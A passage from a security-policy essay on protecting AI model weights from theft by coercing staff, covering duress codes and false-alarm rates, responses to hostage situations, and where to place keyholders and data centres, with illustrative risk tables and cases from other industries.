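The skin readings look better, but a 2.2 per cent failure rate over 100,000 logins a year is 2,200 failures. The normal readings also came from relaxed people, and Gupta and Gao expected more failures in other emotional states. An engineer trying to fix an outage at three in the morning may be stressed without being threatened. Adding the voice readings raised the share of attempts that wrongly passed to between 6 and 15 per cent at most settings. Four more students pulled off the sensors when they became nervous, so the results leave out some of the people who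 reacted most strongly.

The password experiment comes closest to the position of a coerced approver, who has to protect something that belongs to someone else. About 86 per cent of the students felt nervous, and 25 of the 29 held out. One who gave in remarked that the owner could always change her password later. The students faced an angry classmate, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a gang holding a hostage.

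Ethics committees rightly prevent researchers from making people fear for their lives, so laboratory studies cannot show how many people under threat would remember a code, dare to use it and hide that they had done so. Cash machines might have provided this evidence if they had used emergency PINs, which would summon the police while the machine paid out. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever used them and that the data were too poor for a rigorous study. The manufacturer Diebold Nixdorf has since told the American broadcaster 10TV that it has not installed such PINs and knows of no other manufacturer that has.

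### Almost every alarm will be false

Suppose a company's staff log in 100,000 times a year and enter the duress code by mistake 0.01 per cent of the time. That gives ten false alarms a year. If a real emergency happens once in 50 years, and the victim always uses the code, the response team would deal with about 500 false alarms for each real one, so about 0.2 per cent of alarms would be real.

A second check makes the remaining alarms much more likely to be real. If it dismisses 99 per cent of false alarms and recognises 90 per cent of real ones, the company is left with 0.1 false alarms and 0.018 real ones a year, so about 15 per cent of those alarms are real. Using the signal only for the most dangerous actions helps even more. If the company makes 200 full copies of its weights a year, and each copy needs one person to request it and two to approve it, staff enter a code 600 times a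 year.

| Where the company uses the signal | Code entries a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Share after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every login | 100,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 15% |
| Requests and approvals for full copies | 600 | 0.06 | 25% | 97% |

Under the narrower use, a threatened employee cannot signal until the coercer demands a copy, so the company would miss any case that never reaches that point. This still seems the better starting point for most companies, because a team that gets a false alarm about once every 17 years can treat each alarm as an emergency. With alarms that rare, the team would need regular drills to stay in practice.

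The second check also misses one real alarm in ten, so a sensible rule is to block the copy after every alarm, whatever the second check shows, until someone has met the employee in person. The company would use the check only to decide whether to call the police at once. A false alarm would delay a copy that the company had probably planned weeks earlier.

An error rate of 0.01 per cent may be optimistic. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied 2,559 people at a Californian university who confirmed their logins with a second device, and found a failure rate of 4.35 per cent from incomplete confirmations. This figure shows how often routine logins go wrong, although an unfinished login is not the same as a duress code entered by mistake. A company that treated every such failure as a possible duress signal would get 4,350 alarms per 100,000 logins.

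A good duress code is one that people are unlikely to type by accident. One popular home-alarm duress code was the normal code with one added to the last digit, so pressing a neighbouring key could send a silent hostage alarm. The alarm industry removed the feature from its standard for control panels, according to Security Sales & Integration's *SIAC*, which also warns that officers who answer too many false alarms can become complacent. Some US government agencies have used a password followed by a PIN, with any wrong PIN counting as a panic code. Clark and Hengartner point out that mistyping the PIN then raises the alarm.

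Mistakes are harder to correct when the alarm is silent. Hamilton Police, in Canada, say that many people learn they have set off a duress alarm only when they receive the fine. FARA (2019), an American association mainly of officials who work to reduce false alarms, warns that users may not know armed police are on their way. It wants alarm companies to give duress codes only to customers who can show an extreme need. Keyholders would have a good case for one, but most other employees would not.

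For panic buttons at home, FARA recommends covers, two buttons instead of one, or a press of at least two seconds. These features prevent accidental alarms but also make the buttons harder to use for someone whose hands are shaking, and FARA gives no figures on how much harder. It also reports that 20 per cent of alarm owners cause 80 per cent of false alarms. If the same is true of keyholders, the company can prevent most false alarms by retraining a few people.

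In Montgomery County, Maryland, false alarms fell from about 42,800 in 1994 to 24,400 in 1999, even though the number of registered alarm users almost doubled. These figures cover all kinds of alarm, so false duress alarms may have followed a different trend.

### Checking an alarm without exposing it

Telephoning the employee is the obvious second check, but the coercer may be listening. FARA's advice on calling first is inconsistent. It asks alarm companies to call before sending the police to any panic or duress signal, but it exempts duress and hold-up alarms from the two calls it recommends for burglar alarms.

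A company can reduce the danger of calling a threatened employee by having the response team call everyone who requests or approves a full copy of the weights, so that a call does not reveal that anything is wrong. The employee can confirm the emergency with an agreed answer that sounds ordinary. The team can also check some things without contacting the employee, such as whether the company had planned the copy and whether the employee is where they should be.

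Police will need more information than an alarm gives them. FARA and Hamilton Police both prefer emergency calls to silent codes because a caller can explain what is happening. A signal from an office shows where the employee is but not where the family is, and Irish gangs often moved their hostages elsewhere. The company can prepare a file for each keyholder with home addresses, relatives' telephone numbers, cars and schools. It should guard this file as closely as its list of keyholders and let the response team open it only after an alarm.

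According to 10TV, the FTC concluded that a cash-machine robber would usually have left before the police arrived. A waiting period on copying the weights gives the police hours or days to respond instead of minutes. The company should agree in advance with the local police on whom to call and who makes decisions. If someone is taken hostage, police and trained negotiators should decide what to do, because the company's security staff may be tempted to put the weights first.

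### What the coercer should see

The company has to choose what the screen shows after a duress signal. This could be a refusal, a false success, or the same delay that follows every request.

A system's refusal can end the attempt quickly if the coercer already knows that the employee cannot override it, for the reasons Schelling gave. But a refusal is dangerous if it looks like the employee's doing. If the system refused only after someone entered a panic code, the coercer would have reason to blame that person. The FTC thought emergency PINs and alarm buttons might increase the danger to customers in some cases, though it could not say by how much.

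If the theft falsely appears to succeed, the coercer might release the hostage at once. This could work in a street robbery, because the robber wants to leave quickly and may not examine the money until later. But someone stealing weights has good reason to keep the hostage until the file has been tested. If the file fails the test, the coercer will know they were tricked and can still punish the hostage.

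A routine delay does not require the employee to lie about the outcome. Every request for a full copy waits the same number of days, and the employee can truthfully say that nobody can shorten the wait. Clark and Hengartner's lock applies the same principle, since it must behave identically whichever password the user enters. The main drawback is that hostages may be held longer by increasingly impatient captors, and a gang that learned of the delay only after taking a family might panic.

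A routine delay looks safest for a hostage when the attackers want model weights. A false success may be better in a brief robbery, and a refusal works only if it is automatic and well known. This judgement rests on reasoning, because no one appears to have compared how hostages fared under the three approaches. Synnott's Irish cases cannot settle the question because he included only kidnappings that reached the handover of money. Police forces could help by publishing anonymised records of when someone raised an alarm, what the kidnappers saw, and whether anyone was hurt.

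### After the alarm

After the hostages come home, the coercers may still be free and know where the family lives, so the company should offer the family another place to stay without waiting to be asked. It should also assume that the coercers saw every password the employee typed. It should set up new credentials and a new duress code in person, but only if the employee wants to return to a keyholder role. Counselling for the whole household matters as much as the technical work, though there is little evidence on which kinds of support help most after this crime.

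The company will also want to know whether the employee was really under threat. Wolotsky and colleagues note that a dishonest insider might steal something and then claim coercion, and suggest that detecting stress during the login could help settle such disputes. Stress would be weak evidence, because a thief may be as nervous as a victim. A duress signal sent before the copy of the weights was due to leave is better evidence of good faith, but a careful accomplice could send one too.

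The absence of a signal proves even less. An employee who believes that using a hidden alarm could get their child killed may decide not to use it, and nobody can be sure they are wrong. The company should promise in writing not to treat silence as evidence of guilt.

An employer should be lenient with keyholders who send a duress signal by mistake. FARA's *Appropriate Use of Duress, Hold-Up and Panic Alarms* (2024) warns users that they could face stiff penalties for setting off these alarms without an emergency. Fines may make householders more careful, but a keyholder who has been punished for one false alarm may hesitate when the threat is real. A private conversation and another practice session would do more good than a penalty.

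## Choosing where to place people, keys and data centres

A duress signal helps only if the local police can and will rescue the hostages. They may be unable to where extortion is common, and they will not want to if the government itself is making the threat. An AI company can avoid some of this danger by choosing carefully where it puts its most sensitive people and systems.

### Three separate choices

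Operating in a country can mean putting computers there, letting people there control keys and approve copies, or having keyholders who live or travel there with their families. A company can decide each of these separately, though people often treat them as one decision.

Where the computers are determines who can physically reach them, from technicians to soldiers. Where keys are kept and approvals are given determines whom an attacker has to threaten to get the weights released, and where keyholders and their relatives live determines who could carry out the threat.

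A company can run a data centre in Mexico without having any keyholders in the country, but even a company with no Mexican office can be exposed there if an engineer who can release weights spends two months working from a relative's flat in Mexico City. The rule that suspends a keyholder's access during trips should therefore also cover long stays and remote work.

Moving the keys abroad does not protect what a researcher living in the country knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of that knowledge.

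### Splitting approvals between countries

If a company needs *k* of *n* approvers to release the weights, no government should be able to compel *k* of them or block a release by removing more than *n* − *k*. Under a three-of-five rule, both limits allow at most two approvers per country, so the company could place two in one country, two in another and one in a third.

The first limit depends on which government can reach an approver or the approver's family, and it may not be the government of the country where the approver works. An approver in Canada whose parents live in China could face pressure from either government. The company will know about such ties only if staff volunteer them, so it is safer to leave some margin, for example by requiring four of seven approvers to agree and placing no more than two in any country.

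The company's home government has power over it too. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff. The government lifted the order on 30 June. If a similar order barred three of a company's five approvers from approving copies, and the remaining two were too few to approve one, the company could not make a new copy for 18 days. This is tolerable because existing copies would keep running, but a company that spreads approvers across borders should plan for it.

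### The Gulf: little street crime, powerful states

The largest AI site planned outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate (mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025)).

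Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company that constructs the data centre buildings. Nothing suggests that he or G42 has pressed anyone for model weights. But a technician there who received an improper order from the state might have nobody local to report it to.

War has turned out to be the more immediate danger. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE will now probably spread Stargate UAE across the country and may put some of it underground (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). G42 said work was going as planned.

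It is not clear from public sources whether the most capable models' weights will be kept in the UAE. Microsoft says it uses its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't say which ones. This implies that some of those companies' weights are already in the country. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff there, nearly 100 of them engineers, but has not published how many could access the weights.

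### Mexico, Brazil and India

Amazon opened a group of data centres in the Mexican state of Querétaro in January 2025 and said it would invest more than $5 billion over 15 years. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and TikTok announced a large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará that December. Outsiders can learn little from such plans about which models a site will hold.

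Cloud companies' lists of where customers can use each model give some clues about where the weights are held. A customer can sometimes require that a request stay within a particular region, and the provider can promise this only if it has the weights there. The table draws on AWS's *Regional availability by models* and on Microsoft's mid-2026 list of OpenAI models for customers who pay by the token.

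| Place | Can Amazon process Claude Opus 5.5 entirely there? | OpenAI models Microsoft can process entirely there |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | No | Only models for search and speech |
| Brazil | No | Only one older model for search |
| Mexico | No | None listed |
| India | No | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, plus search and speech models |
| Southern England | Yes | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, plus search models |
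| Eastern United States | Yes, in Virginia | Several, including GPT-5.1 |

Customers in all four higher-risk places can still use Claude Opus 5.5, but Amazon may send their requests to any supported commercial region worldwide. Some of those requests could run on a local copy, so a "no" in the table does not prove that the weights are absent. Microsoft also sells reserved capacity under separate terms.

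The lists are not good evidence that companies avoid places with a lot of extortion. Microsoft offers nearly the same local models in southern India as in southern England. Demand, chip supply and data-protection law probably explain much of the pattern. Whatever the reason, Amazon can run its own Nova Pro and Nova Lite entirely within the UAE, but it handles Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer and more capable, through a wider network.

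### What governments and companies require

American export rules mostly concern chips. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, provided both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The statement doesn't list the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for a clear roadmap for such exports and discusses making the requirements public. Publishing them would let outsiders check whether the requirements cover threats to staff or only chip smuggling.

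In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that created an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models and planned security conditions for companies storing them in riskier countries (Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*). The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Its replacement removes the category for weights (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The June order against Anthropic shows that the government can still restrict a particular model.

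The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Asian countries, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). An American AI company could therefore still equip a site in Brazil. Because the rule is meant to prevent diversion, it would do little to help an engineer there if a gang were holding the engineer's child.

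The companies' own conditions come closer to addressing the problem. Stargate UAE is the first project in OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for foreign governments (OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*). In its security principles for that programme, OpenAI says nobody will get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It also says some advanced models may be incompatible with "certain deployment environments", and that it will assess the risk before each deployment. These promises are sensible, but the principles do not mention coercion, and a gang or a government can threaten someone OpenAI has approved as easily as someone it has not.

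Microsoft and G42 have a binding agreement on cybersecurity, physical security and customer checks, which they developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement gives Microsoft a remedy if G42 breaches it, but it is much less clear what Microsoft could do if a state agency gave G42's employees an order under Emirati law.

### One site under three arrangements

A company planning a data centre in a country with powerful security services and widespread extortion could run the site in three ways.

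With **local access**, engineers at the site can copy or change usable weights, much like their colleagues at headquarters. This makes repairs quick and needs no special hardware.

With **keys abroad**, the site stores encrypted weights, and people in other countries control the key that decrypts them. When a machine starts, it sends proof of the code it is running to a hardware security module abroad, which releases the key only if the company has approved that code. If the module doesn't renew the key before it expires, for example after a day, the hardware erases the weights. Local staff replace parts and keep the power on, but they have no password that can release the key or the weights.

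With **lesser models only**, the company never sends its best weights to the site. Local staff can access the models stored there, and requests for the best models go to another country.

If engineers have local access to the weights, a criminal gang that seizes an engineer's family will probably get them, unless the limits on copying are strong. If the keys are held abroad, the engineer has nothing useful to give, and the gang would also have to coerce approvers in several other countries. If only lesser models are kept locally, the gang can steal them but gains little. A gang that is misinformed about the arrangement could still attack the engineer, so staff need protection in every case.

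A host government has more options. It can post officers inside the building for months, order technicians to help and forbid them to tell anyone. Keeping the keys abroad stops the government from simply demanding a password, but the machines still hold decrypted weights while running, and confidential computing does not yet reliably protect those weights from someone with laboratory equipment and physical access. The government could also threaten to close the site unless the company moved the keys into the country. That threat becomes more serious as the company spends more on the site, and Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project.

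RAND's warning about countries whose intelligence services use state power at home matters most when a company is choosing locations. RAND doesn't name the countries or say how much harder it is to protect weights there. An American company with a branch in such a country is in a somewhat better position than a company based there, because its headquarters can cut the branch off, but its local employees would still be subject to that state's power.

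Sabotage is easier than theft under all three arrangements, since anyone who can cut the power can stop the site. Soldiers did much the same in Myanmar's data centres. The damage is limited if the company has other copies of the weights and does no training there. With local access, a coerced engineer could do worse harm by quietly altering the model customers are using. If the keys are abroad, the machines can reject weights that lack the right signatures, but a broken link to the key server can also shut the site down.

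### Putting numbers on the comparison

All the values in the next table are invented. Theft of the best weights counts as a loss of 100 units. Criminals make a serious attempt to steal them in 4 per cent of years, and the host state does so in 2 per cent. Sabotage closes the site in 5 per cent of years, or 6 per cent if the site depends on keys held abroad. Each closure counts as a loss of 10 units, or 6 if the site has only lesser models.

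| | Local access | Keys abroad | Lesser models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that criminals succeed if they try | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the host state succeeds if it tries | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Loss if either succeeds | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Expected yearly loss from criminal coercion | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected yearly loss from host-state coercion | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Expected yearly loss from sabotage | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
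| **Total** | **4.3** | **1.4** | **0.5** |

Moving the keys abroad cuts the expected loss by about two-thirds, and keeping the best models out cuts it by almost nine-tenths. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Local access | Keys abroad | Lesser models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Criminals try in 40% of years | 22.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
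| The host state tries in 20% of years and defeats the hardware 80% of the time | 20.5 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Local staff can get the keys in an emergency | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| The lesser model is worth half as much as the best one | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Controlling keys from abroad works well against criminals, even if they try ten times as often. Against a determined host state, it protects the weights only as well as the hardware does, and in the third row of the table it is little better than local access. An emergency bypass removes the benefit, and the company still has a site that stops working if its link abroad fails.

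Which of the two safer arrangements is better depends on how much the lesser model is worth. On the original assumptions, keeping the keys abroad is better once the lesser model is worth more than about 29 per cent of the best one. A company that calls last year's model "less sensitive" should check whether it would still be so if an attacker could remove its safeguards or train it further. The company can also combine the two arrangements by controlling the lesser model's keys from abroad.

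The calculation leaves out what the company earns by running its best model locally. If losing the best weights would cost $10 billion, one unit is $100 million, and running the best model locally with its keys abroad adds about $90 million a year in expected losses compared with running lesser models. A company that expects to earn more than that from customers it cannot serve from another country might reasonably accept the extra risk. But a thief could also use the model to harm other people, and the company's accounts would not include those losses.

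Local access ranks last or nearly last in every row. It would make sense only where the company trusted the local police and government about as much as those at home.

### What oil, mining and finance companies have done

Companies in other industries have long had staff in places where kidnapping is common. Their experience is useful mainly as a series of individual cases, since no study appears to have compared the safety of firms that moved staff with that of firms that didn't.

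In December 2006, after car bombs exploded at oil companies' compounds in Nigeria, Shell moved the families of its expatriate staff out of the Niger Delta. This protected those families from kidnappers but didn't help Nigerian employees, who had no other home to go to. Kidnappers increasingly took Nigerians, including relatives of prominent people. An AI company would make the same mistake if it withdrew its foreign engineers and left local ones with the same access.

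Distance also protected oil workers less than the companies had hoped. In June 2008, militants in speedboats attacked Shell's Bonga oil field, about 120 kilometres offshore. They kidnapped an American from a supply vessel, and Shell temporarily stopped production.

The attack on the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria in January 2013 shows the risk of relying on a host state's protection. BP, the Norwegian company Statoil and Algeria's state oil company ran the plant together. Militants seized it, and about 40 workers died. Statoil's investigation found that the companies had depended heavily on the Algerian army to keep attackers away and were not prepared for it to fail. Algeria's government had a strong reason to defend the plant because it was a partner in it, but an AI company may have to rely on a government that would like the weights for itself.

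Mining companies can run complicated sites from far away. Rio Tinto controls trains, trucks and drills at its iron ore mines in Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres to the south. It did this to save money and improve safety, not because of kidnappers, so the example doesn't show whether remote control protects employees from threats. People still have to work at the mines, as they would at a data centre.

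The best statistical evidence is *Capital Crimes* (2010), in which Rony Pshisva and Gustavo Suarez compared companies' investment with kidnapping in different parts of Colombia. Firms invested less where kidnappers targeted firms, but homicides, guerrilla attacks and kidnappings in general had no significant effect. The result also held for firms that sold their goods abroad, so weak local demand is unlikely to explain it. Managers evidently responded to threats against people like themselves, and such threats are a better guide to where to place staff than the general crime rate. The study cannot show whether firms that invested less kept their staff safer.

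### National ratings and targeted attacks

National ratings hide large local differences in crime, so a company should use figures for a city or state where they exist. Mexico's data centres, for example, cluster in Querétaro, where neither the national extortion rate nor Sinaloa's murder rate is a good measure of the danger. But local figures don't cover every risk, because keyholders travel and a technician's parents may live in another state.

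The country is usually the right unit for assessing the risk of coercion by a government, because the same intelligence law applies in a quiet suburb as in a violent port. A company therefore needs a local measure of the risk from gangs and a national measure of the risk from the state, since a place can do well on one and badly on the other.

Targeted attacks also happen in safe countries, including against cryptocurrency holders in France. Kent, in southern England, has a low kidnapping rate, but in February 2006 a gang there kidnapped a cash depot manager with his wife and child and stole £53 million. Strong controls are therefore needed everywhere, with location as an additional protection. A safe country still helps, because fewer groups there have practice in holding hostages and the police are more likely to find them, but it can't make up for letting one engineer release the weights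 alone.

### Few sites or many

Another objection is that concentrating valuable things creates a single target. The Kent depot, for example, held so much cash that the thieves filled their lorry and still left more than £150 million behind. If a company keeps all its weights and keyholders in one safe city, attackers will know where to look.

Storing the weights at more sites increases the risk of theft but reduces the risk that sabotage shuts down every site. For example, if each site independently has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing the weights to a thief and a 5 per cent chance of a shutdown, adding a second site raises the annual chance of theft to about 4 per cent and lowers the chance that every site shuts down in the same year to 0.25 per cent.

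| Sites with the best weights | Chance of at least one theft | Chance that every site is down at some point in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | At most 0.25% |
| 3 | 5.9% | At most 0.01% |
| 5 | 9.6% | Almost zero |

Going from one site to two doubles the risk of theft but cuts the risk of a complete shutdown at least twentyfold. A third site adds almost as much risk of theft as the second but much less protection against a shutdown. Two or three sites therefore seem enough for the best weights, provided that one event cannot close them all. The Iranian attacks damaged data centres in two countries in the same month, so two sites on the Gulf would not meet this condition.

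The Emirati plan to disperse the campus makes sense against missiles, but it could increase the risk of coercion because every extra building needs its own technicians and guards, who could be threatened. The company could limit this risk by sending the weights of its best models to only one or two buildings and using the others for less capable models.

Keyholders do not need to be near the computers or each other. A company can keep two sites and still spread its keyholders over three countries, which greatly weakens the single-target objection.

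### Fairness to poorer countries

The most serious objection is that such policies punish people for the crime and bad government they already suffer from. A country that AI companies avoid may lose investment, skilled jobs and a say in how the technology develops. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in selling AI services in more countries, warns of a growing risk that uneven access to AI will widen economic and social gaps.

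Companies can avoid many of the drawbacks by restricting only what they need to. A company can keep release powers out of a country and still have data centres, offices and customers there. People in Mexico, Brazil and India can already use Claude Opus 5.5 through Amazon's worldwide network, and for some models AWS charges less when requests can be processed anywhere in the world than when they must stay within one part of it.

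A hospital or ministry whose rules forbid sending data abroad cannot use a model that runs only abroad. Distance also adds delay, so the Abu Dhabi campus is attractive partly because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. For customers who need a model hosted locally, keeping the keys abroad is a reasonable compromise when the main danger is criminals, but the hardware is not yet secure enough to protect the best models this way from the host state.

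Restricting the most trusted jobs to a few rich countries also hurts engineers elsewhere, because a gifted engineer in São Paulo would have to move to get one. A company can soften this by paying for the whole family to relocate, and by giving local engineers senior work that doesn't include the power to release weights. The restriction should apply to anyone living in a city where extortion is common, whatever their nationality, so that a Brazilian living in London can still become a keyholder.

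Fairness also requires applying the same tests to every country. A rule based on extortion alone would mostly restrict poorer countries. Considering state power as well would restrict some rich and orderly ones, and a company would have to ask the same questions about its own government. Publishing the tests and repeating them every year would give a country a way to qualify, for instance by investigating more extortion cases or by passing a law that bars it from compelling local staff to help obtain weights. A company would still have to decide how far to trust such a law, because the government that could break it would also be responsible for enforcing it.
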